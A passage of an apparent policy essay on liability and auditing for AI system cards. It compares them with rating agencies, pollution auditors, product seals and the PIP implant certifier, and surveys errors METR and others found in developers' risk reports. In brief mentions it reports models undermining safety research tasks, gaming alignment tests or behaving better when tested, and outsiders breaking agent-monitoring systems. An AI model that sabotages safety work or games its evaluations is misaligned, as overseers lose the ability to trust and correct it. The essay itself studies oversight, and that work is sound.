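All these reforms still let the borrower choose and pay its rating agency. The Dodd-Frank Act also required the SEC to study and set up a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to rate complex securities. The SEC finished the study in December 2012, but Dimitrov and colleagues noted that it had still not created an alternative system by April 2014.

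Researchers did test such a system in the Indian state of Gujarat, on auditors who measure industrial pollution. The state requires heavily polluting plants to submit audits by private firms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They left 240 under the existing system and placed 233, chosen at random, under a new one. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, sets out the differences:

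| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool |
| Fee | Agreed with the plant | Fixed |
| Re-checks | Not part of the system | Independent agencies repeat a random selection of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent teams measure pollution at plants in both groups. Under the existing system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did.

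Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Firms that audited plants in both groups during the same period reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the difference came from the system rather than the firms' skill or character.

The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the existing system. This was a modest improvement, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Plants had a reason to respond because the auditors' reports went to a state regulator that could penalise or close them. Accurate reports might not have reduced emissions if nobody had acted on them.

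This is the strongest evidence available on how to make outside checkers more truthful, because the experiment assigned plants to the new system at random. But it is not evidence for liability. The experiment changed who hired and paid the auditors and how likely they were to be caught, without giving anyone a new right to sue an auditor for a false report.

The experiment also cannot show which of those changes mattered most, because each plant under the new system got all of them together. A randomly assigned auditor on a fixed fee no longer has to please the plant, but it could still save money by inventing the readings. Re-checks discourage that, and might have worked on their own, with plants still choosing their auditors. The bonus came a year later, but its effect cannot be isolated either, because every auditor in the new system got it at once, after a year in which they could also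 learn how the re-checks worked. A legislature that copied only random assignment, or only central payment, could not count on the same result.

Re-checks would suit the measurements in a system card, such as how often the model declines harmful requests, because a second team can repeat the test. They would help less with judgements, such as whether a model could replace scarce weapons experts, because two honest teams may disagree. Assigning auditors at random would also be harder than in Gujarat, which had many plants and auditors, because advanced AI has few developers and few organisations with the skill to test their models.

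The reform also had much to correct in Gujarat, where auditors had been hiding most violations. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators misreport on anything like that scale, so the same reform would probably reduce false reports by much less. It could still help with subtler forms of influence, such as an evaluator softening its wording to win the next contract.

### A magazine's seal on a pair of shoes

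Courts have sometimes imposed liability on certifiers without any statute like the 1933 Act. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (California Court of Appeal, 1969), Hanberry had bought a pair of shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine. The magazine used the seal to tell buyers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. Hanberry slipped on a vinyl floor and was badly hurt. She sued Hearst, the magazine's publisher, alleging that it had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

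The trial court dismissed the claims against Hearst, but the appeal court allowed a claim for negligent misrepresentation to go ahead. Hearst had not made or sold the shoes, but it had earned money from the advertising and the seal, and had encouraged shoppers to trust its judgement. If it had no reasonable basis for that judgement, it could be liable to someone who relied on the seal and was injured.

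The court refused to hold Hearst strictly liable. The magazine's seal endorsed a type of shoe, but strict liability would also have made Hearst liable for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. The judges thought only the businesses that make and supply a product should bear that risk. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator would have to test a model carefully but would not be liable for a fault the developer introduced afterwards.

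Section 11 divides responsibility in much the same way but reverses the burden of proof. Hanberry would have had to prove that Hearst was careless, which is hard when the certifier holds all the records of its tests.

Few plaintiffs have relied on *Hanberry* successfully. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the same court noted that *Hanberry* was the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product in its advertisements. The court rejected a claim against a magazine that had carried an advertisement without endorsing the product. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a later case about poultry certified as humanely raised, in which the buyer could not rely on *Hanberry* because no one had been physically injured. A business that lost only money after trusting an AI evaluator would face the same obstacle.

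The *Hanberry* ruling decided only that the claim over the seal could proceed if the allegations were true. It does not show whether Hearst tested products more carefully afterwards.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled implants with industrial silicone instead of medical-grade gel. The fraud came to light in 2010 and may have affected 300,000 women in 65 countries, according to DW's *European court rules women have little chance of compensation* (2017). PIP went into liquidation, so women and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP under EU safety rules.

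Those rules relied on private certifiers, which manufacturers chose and paid. TÜV said its job was to inspect PIP's manufacturing process and that it was never required to check the implants themselves. A French court rejected that defence in 2013 and ordered TÜV to pay millions of euros. In July 2015 an appeal court cleared the company, so hundreds of women would have to return the money (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015).

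In January 2017 another French court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of 20,000 women. The following month, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German patient's claim for €40,000. It held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but that they had to investigate once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. This resembles the red-flag test that Cote applied to WorldCom's underwriters.

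The French courts then had to decide whether TÜV had missed a warning sign. Medical Xpress (2018) reported that France's highest court reopened the matter in October 2018, while TÜV insisted that the fraud was "undetectable". An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021. It found an obvious mismatch between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women.

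Three months later, a Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent. DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reported that about 2,700 women were due compensation. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) notes that the court rejected many other claims. Both sides challenged that year's appeal judgments, and France's highest court delivered four more decisions in May 2023, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023).

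German courts consistently sided with the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In November 2023, the company announced that the dismissal of the last German claim had become final (*PIP breast implants*, 2023). By its count, German courts had issued more than 240 decisions in its favour, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims.

A certifier would have trouble telling from these judgments how much checking was enough. The certifier, the manufacturer and the EU rules were the same in each case, yet courts disagreed for a decade about whether the certifier had been careless. An AI evaluator facing similar uncertainty might refuse to certify at all, or charge more to cover the risk of losing a case despite having done good work.

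The gel records also show that a certifier can follow an agreed procedure and still miss a fraud. Comparing purchases with production takes only simple arithmetic, but the inspector has to ask for both sets of figures. An AI evaluator could similarly miss a false claim if it read only the developer's written procedures, and a dishonest developer could hide its test logs, as PIP hid its industrial gel.

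These lawsuits cannot show whether the threat of liability made certifiers more careful in general, because they arise only after something has gone wrong and leave out the implants that certifiers correctly rejected. The EU also changed certifiers' duties directly. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires them to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, even without a warning sign. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier.

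## What outside checks of system cards have found

Since the start of 2025, evaluators, journalists and the developers themselves have found mistakes in published claims about AI models. Most of the well-documented cases concern Anthropic, partly because it has let METR compare some of its claims with unpublished material. Several come from the company's risk reports. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a risk report covers all of Anthropic's models over several months. The company published its first in February 2026 and its second in August.

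### Wrong figures

In the February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

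Five of the 16 employees had at first given less reassuring answers, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result was therefore that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one had not said. When METR (2026) published its findings on May 8, it still expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

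Correcting the count would not have made the survey much more convincing, because the lowest answer was "<50% chance". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have given the same answer. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use.

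OpenAI made a simpler mistake when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A chart in the launch video put the model's deception rate on a set of coding tasks at 50%. The correct figure, in OpenAI's written announcement, was 16.5%. Viewers noticed within hours, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had botched its charts. The error made OpenAI's model look worse, so it was almost certainly an accident.

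### Omissions

The most serious known omission concerns Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which are programs called classifiers that check conversations with a model and block dangerous ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters were off from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record-keeping.

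In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk as very low without considering these platforms. It disclosed the gap itself in August and changed the February rating to low. To find out whether anyone had misused the access, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but finding it also led the company to think other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely.

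In Google's best-known omission, the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It published the card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. During those weeks, people were using the model with no safety claims to check.

### Overstatements

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also admitted it was less confident than before that it was below that threshold.

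METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was even less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

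In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to measure.

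Nobody could prove that the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was false. Most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, but Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. One benchmark-based estimate was 1.9, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. The misleading omission is much easier to establish, because that only requires comparing the public and private versions, but the public cannot make that comparison or fully check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

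Anthropic also had its own model, Mythos 5, look for overstatements in a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's intentions. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review described the draft as largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published anyway. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so its reviewers could judge the reasoning but, unlike Mythos 5, could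 not compare it with the underlying records.

Simula, a Norwegian research centre with no inside access, looked for overstatements in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It did not test the models, which Anthropic had shut down worldwide at the time because of a US export order.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the card mainly for its emphasis. Tests by the UK government's AI institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The model had also become worse at resisting hidden instructions and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but Simula's researchers thought it had placed the bad news under a reassuring headline. The seven-fold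 increase is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, which may still be small. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

Simula also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's best benchmark results, because the results depended on private tests, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic did not offer to customers. Other developers' cards had the same problem. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test questions that had leaked into its training data, though it still disclosed more about these leaks than OpenAI or Google did.

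Outsiders with access to a model may get a different score from the developer's even if neither made a mistake. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains that Fable 5 refused some test questions because of its safeguards, and that evaluators could count these refusals as failures or pass the questions to an older model. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, the older model answered about 8% of the tasks.

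In April 2025, Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick's high position on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had earned that position with a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. Meta had called the tested version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### Claims that went out of date

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI released the following April, it scored about 10%. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch also used a different set of problems, so the two scores were not directly comparable. The original figure may have been accurate for the model OpenAI tested, but customers could not buy that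 model.

Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration have changed several times in a few months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in a card for a Haiku model. Anthropic wrote in its November 9 card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the doubling threshold. The next day it announced in a securities filing that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is based on what Anthropic expects from future ones. Someone who read only the card would still have missed the more important news that the company had met the threshold.

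Anthropic revised the Fable 5 card when it changed a safeguard. The original card disclosed that Fable 5 would be less effective at helping people build rival AI models, and that this limit would "not be visible to the user". Simula called the limit a covert safeguard. Anthropic later replaced it with one that passes such requests to an Opus model, and added the change to a list at the front of the card.

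### What the surveys count

Systematic surveys of developers' disclosures have mostly measured how much companies disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

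A high score does not mean the disclosures are true. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the index, Anthropic gets three of the first 18 points, all of which concern training data. It gets no point for the size of its training data because it openly declined to disclose it. A rival that published a false number could have earned the point. Another indicator covers the pay and working conditions of the people who produce training data, and a developer can earn that point by stating that it does not know them. Chae and colleagues counted safety-related keywords in model cards, so a false claim to have tested for biological risks would count as much as a true one.

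*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of securities filings, comes closer to checking disclosures against events. It uses 9,001 incidents from three public databases, in each of which an AI system had contributed to harm, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used such systems. An AI model sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched those a human gave to samples of each.

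For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the event:

| Did the company's filings mention that type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no such risk in its filings before or afterwards. Across all companies, filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but in 2% of cases involving damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the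 incidents themselves.

Sorting the risks into 24 types makes the gap look larger. If any warning about harm from AI counted as a match, the share of incidents with no disclosure would fall from 50% to 26%. On the other hand, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which a reader would have learned little.

Companies can already be liable for false or misleading filings, so the study shows how much goes undisclosed even under that kind of liability. Most of the omissions were probably legal, because the law requires companies to disclose only risks that matter to investors. A liability rule for system cards would have the same gap if it defined "material" as what matters to paying customers, since the people a model harms are often not its customers.

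Allmendinger and colleagues also cite cybersecurity research that bears on vague wording. Companies that warned of cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were informative. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings regardless of their actual exposure.

### Why nobody knows the error rate

The cases above are errors that someone happened to find and was free to publish. No one has taken a random sample of claims from system cards and checked each against the developer's records, so we don't know whether 1% or 20% of the claims are wrong, or whether Anthropic's cards are more accurate than Google's.

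Some errors are removed before publication. Anthropic shared drafts of a 2025 pilot report with its evaluator, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR also reviewed two versions of a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. Other errors stay hidden because no outsider has seen the records.

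Developers that disclose more tend to have more known errors. METR could find the miscounted survey answer only because Anthropic had published the survey result and answered questions about it. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was grateful for the August report because it revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. He had expected mistakes at least as bad. A company that published a six-page card and let nobody check it would have fewer known errors, whatever the quality of its safeguards.

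### Which errors liability might have prevented

Several of the mistakes would have been cheap to catch, and a developer that expected to pay for them would probably have done so:

| Problem | What would have caught it | Would strict liability have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscounted survey answer | Comparing the sentence with 16 replies | Probably |
| GPT-5 deception chart | Comparing the chart with the written results | Probably |
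| Contractor conversations without filters | Checking that the filters ran on every platform | Perhaps, if someone had thought of those platforms |
| "Not yet by a factor of 2" | Comparing the public and private reports | Probably, though the new wording might have been vaguer |
| Bad news under a reassuring headline | An independent editor | Unlikely, because the facts were in the card |
| o3's mathematics score | Retesting the released version | Only if the developer had to update old claims |
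| Gemini 2.5 Pro's late card | Nothing, since there was no card to check | No, unless the law set a deadline |

The "probably" entries assume that somebody could make the developer pay. Under Section 11, damages depend on the buyer's loss, and it is hard to identify a customer who lost money because of any of these errors. Anthropic searched the contractors' conversations and found no clear misuse, so even its most serious omission might have left no one with a claim for damages. In the earlier model of a developer's choices, L would then be close to zero, and checking would not be worth its cost. A fixed penalty, which a regulator could impose without proof of loss, would give the developer a stronger reason to check.

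Strict liability could also have discouraged Anthropic from correcting the February report. The company did not know about the contractor gap when it wrote the report, so it would not have been liable for the mistake under a scienter standard. Under strict liability, its August disclosure would have been the best evidence against it. A legislature could reduce this problem by lowering the penalty for errors that a developer finds and promptly corrects itself.

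## Why tests of AI capabilities are harder to audit than accounts

METR and others found most of the errors by comparing published statements with records. That works only if the record can settle the question. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can plan a cyberattack. The model fails, and the system card accurately reports the failure recorded in the logs. The model may still be able to plan one, so a third-party evaluator that vouched for the card would have to decide whether the test was good enough to reveal that ability. Financial auditors face the same kind of question, but they have tools that AI evaluators mostly lack.

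### What a financial auditor can rely on

An auditor can use accounting standards to judge whether a figure is correct. For example, US rules set out when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two competent accountants who read the same contract should usually record the same amount in the same year.

A company's ledger records every transaction at least twice. A $10,000 sale on credit appears both as revenue and as money that a customer owes. The sale should also produce an order, a delivery note and eventually a bank payment. Anyone who invents a sale has to fake these records too, and an auditor can check an entry by looking for them.

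An auditor can check some of the figures in a company's accounts with outsiders, by asking its bank how much money the company has there and asking its customers how much they owe.

Auditors cannot check every invoice at a large company, so they check a sample. If all 59 invoices in a random sample have proper approval, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the year's invoices lack it.

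US states license the accountants who sign audits. Since 2002 a national body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, has also set standards for audits of public companies and inspected the firms that do them. Bad audits still happen, but a court can compare them with written standards. In *BarChris*, Berardi's firm had a written audit programme, and McLean could point to the steps Berardi had skipped.

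| What auditors use | Nearest equivalent in AI testing | Main weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting standards | The developer's own thresholds and test methods | Each developer writes its own and can change them |
| The ledger | Test logs | They show what the model did, not everything it could do |
| Confirmation from banks and customers | A second team repeats the test | The second team needs the model, and may repeat a flaw in the test |
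| Samples from a complete list | A set of test questions | Nobody has a list of everything users will ask |
| Licences and inspections | None | Anyone can call themselves an evaluator |

AI evaluators do have one advantage over financial auditors, who can't make a company repeat last year's business. An evaluator with access to the same model can rerun the test and see whether the score is similar.

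### How an honest result can mislead

A model that completes a task in a fair test has shown that it can do the task. When a model fails, the testers may have written poor instructions, supplied the wrong tools or given up too soon. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability. If elicitation is incomplete, the score is only a lower bound on that ability, as OpenAI warned in its system card for o1. OpenAI reported in 2024 that GPT-4's score on one set of software repair tasks ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the software that people had built around the model.

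A lower bound on what a model can do is useful to a customer, but supporting a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound. A developer that wants to release the model has little commercial reason to search harder for one.

Tests of safeguards have the same weakness, because the testers may miss an attack that works. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026 in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents inside their companies. One person worked on Anthropic's systems and two on OpenAI's, and they found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

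A model may also do well on a test partly from memory, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people post test questions and their answers. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular older set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

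Leaked virology questions would make a model look more dangerous than it is, while training on material that resembles a safety test can make it look safer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game tests of their alignment (how reliably they act as their developers intend). Cotra works at METR but was expressing personal views.

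A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves better, the result won't show how it behaves with customers. METR raised this concern in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although it agreed that the risk was low. Companies sometimes make themselves look better for their auditors too. Russo arranged for BarChris to have extra cash on December 31, but an auditor could have discovered that by reading the January bank statements.

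Scores also depend on the test setup. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts will solve it 83% of the time if testers allow five independent attempts and count the best one. A developer could honestly publish either figure. Scores can also change with time limits, computing budgets, grading rules and standing instructions, like those that raised Fable 5.1's share of harmless replies.

Financial accounts cover a period that has ended, whereas AI developers keep changing the models they sell and the software around them. OpenAI, for example, released a different version of o3 from the one that had earned a high mathematics score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

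### What 100 trials without a failure can prove

Even without these problems, a model could decline all of 100 harmful requests chosen independently and at random, and still have a true failure rate well above zero.

If a model fails on each request with probability p, its chance of completing n requests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a 3% failure rate therefore has about a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing a test that requires 100 requests without a failure.

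At 95% confidence, testers rule out only the failure rates that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
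| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

For larger tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

The trials must also be independent. If testers write ten requests and reword each one ten times, they have 100 results. But if the ten versions of each request always succeed or fail together, those results count as only ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as 26%.

A determined attacker may succeed even if the model's failure rate is low. If the model fails on 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also look for wording that the testers never considered.

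The auditor's sample of 59 invoices relies on the same formula, but the auditor picks from a complete list of the year's invoices, so the result applies to all of them. The result of an AI test applies only to requests like those the testers chose. A system card that reports "no failures in 100 trials" can be accurate, but the test can't support the much larger claim that "the model does not fail."

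### Accounts contain estimates too

An accountant might object that accounts are less certain than this comparison suggests. A US bank must estimate how much it will lose on its loans over their whole lives. If a bank has lent $100 million in equal loans, expects 2% of its borrowers to default and expects to lose half of what they owe, its estimated loss is $1 million. The auditor can't check that estimate against the actual loss, because most of the borrowers who will default haven't done so yet.

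Under US auditing standards, an auditor can test such an estimate in three ways. It can examine the bank's method, data and assumptions. It can make its own estimate and compare the two. It can look at what has happened since the date of the accounts.

METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It criticised the small sample and the wording of Anthropic's staff survey, and objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion only because of its own tests and because there were no public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release.

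An outsider can review a judgement about AI without knowing the right answer, but an auditor reviewing a bank's estimate of loan losses has better evidence. The bank has records of thousands of earlier loans, and each year's defaults show whether its past estimates were too low. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a new model may differ so much from the last one that past experience is a poor guide. Accounting standards also define the loss that a bank must estimate, while AI developers write most of their own danger thresholds.

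Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" the risk that humans lose control of AI, because companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to prove or disprove and researchers haven't agreed how to measure it. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish much more evidence. Cotra's argument is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe overall, but it doesn't apply to a claim that the model declined 94.67% of a fixed set of requests.

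### Which claims an evaluator could audit now

With access to the model, the tests and the developer's records, an evaluator could already check much of a system card:

| Class of claim | What an evaluator can check now | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | Whether the figure matches the logs, and whether repeating the test gives a similar result | That the test brought out the model's full ability, or predicts its behaviour in use |
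| Records of process | Emails, access logs, contracts and dates | That the process was good enough |
| Judgements | Whether the method is sound and the evidence supports the conclusion | That the conclusion is correct |
| Predictions | The data and assumptions behind the forecast | Whether it will come true |

Records of process are the most like ordinary accounts, and evaluators can check them without any advance in the science of AI testing. In the case of Anthropic's missing biological weapons filters, for example, an evaluator could have listed every platform where people used the models and asked for proof that the filters were running on each.

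Measurements are harder to audit because the evaluator must also decide whether the description of the test is complete enough not to mislead. An evaluator would be safer certifying that a model got a certain score, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts, than certifying that it lacks an ability.

A rule for system cards could let an evaluator certify the table of test results without certifying the developer's conclusion about biological weapons, just as Section 11 lets an expert certify only part of a registration statement. Judgements would need separate treatment anyway, because securities law has special rules for opinions.

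### The Frontier AI Auditing proposal

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues published a plan for audits that go well beyond testing a model. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

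The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Testing a model in isolation can miss dangers that come from how the company uses it, such as the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend that developers of the most advanced AI start there. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors would see more confidential information, depend less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

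Current methods can't yet rule out deception in AI tests, which limits what a court could fairly expect of an evaluator. Financial auditors must plan their work to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. If a legislature copied that duty for system cards, evaluators would have to look for deception they might not be able to detect. A court could still expect them to notice warning signs, such as a survey result that doesn't match the answers.

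For these audits, developers might have to share the inner workings of their models, training details, records of how they use computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. Auditors would also interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system might summarize material too sensitive even for them to read.

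Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as management, at intervals, look again after a new release or serious incident, and use software to watch for daily changes. This would help catch claims that go out of date after publication, which a single inspection beforehand can't do.

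To stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, the plan calls for standard contract terms and public disclosure of financial ties. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting certain work. An oversight body modelled on the one for US financial auditors could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the body's standards.

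The plan also includes a safe harbour for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith. It would protect only auditors who followed established best practices, and Brundage and colleagues say it should not create a "liability gap". Like the due diligence defence, it would make protection depend on how well the auditor did its work. But somebody first has to establish the practices, and if they were weak, the safe harbour could protect an auditor that followed a checklist and missed an obvious problem. Contributors to the plan include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and might benefit from the safe harbour.

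### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced its own arrangement, the research organisation GovAI recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that developers give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It said the assessments should cover at least the monitoring, permissions and security of AI agents inside the company, and the alignment of the models. It also recommended continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way for evaluators to escalate serious concerns.

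Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators would see more of this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. Anthropic also said that evaluators should have expertise in testing advanced models and own no shares in the company they evaluate.

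The METR team has six members (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified (Neely, *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, 2026). Neely points out that Anthropic still decides which information falls into those categories.

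These terms are stronger than those of some earlier work. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies received a draft a week before publication for notice, not approval, but could have withdrawn at any point. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims under older terms that included a veto. The terms of METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research also gave the company broader powers to redact than those reported in October.

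| METR's work | Developer's power over publication | What the developer could remove |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot in early 2026 | Could withdraw partway through | Any non-public information about itself |
| Review of misalignment claims, October 20 | Could veto the review | Any part, though Anthropic removed nothing |
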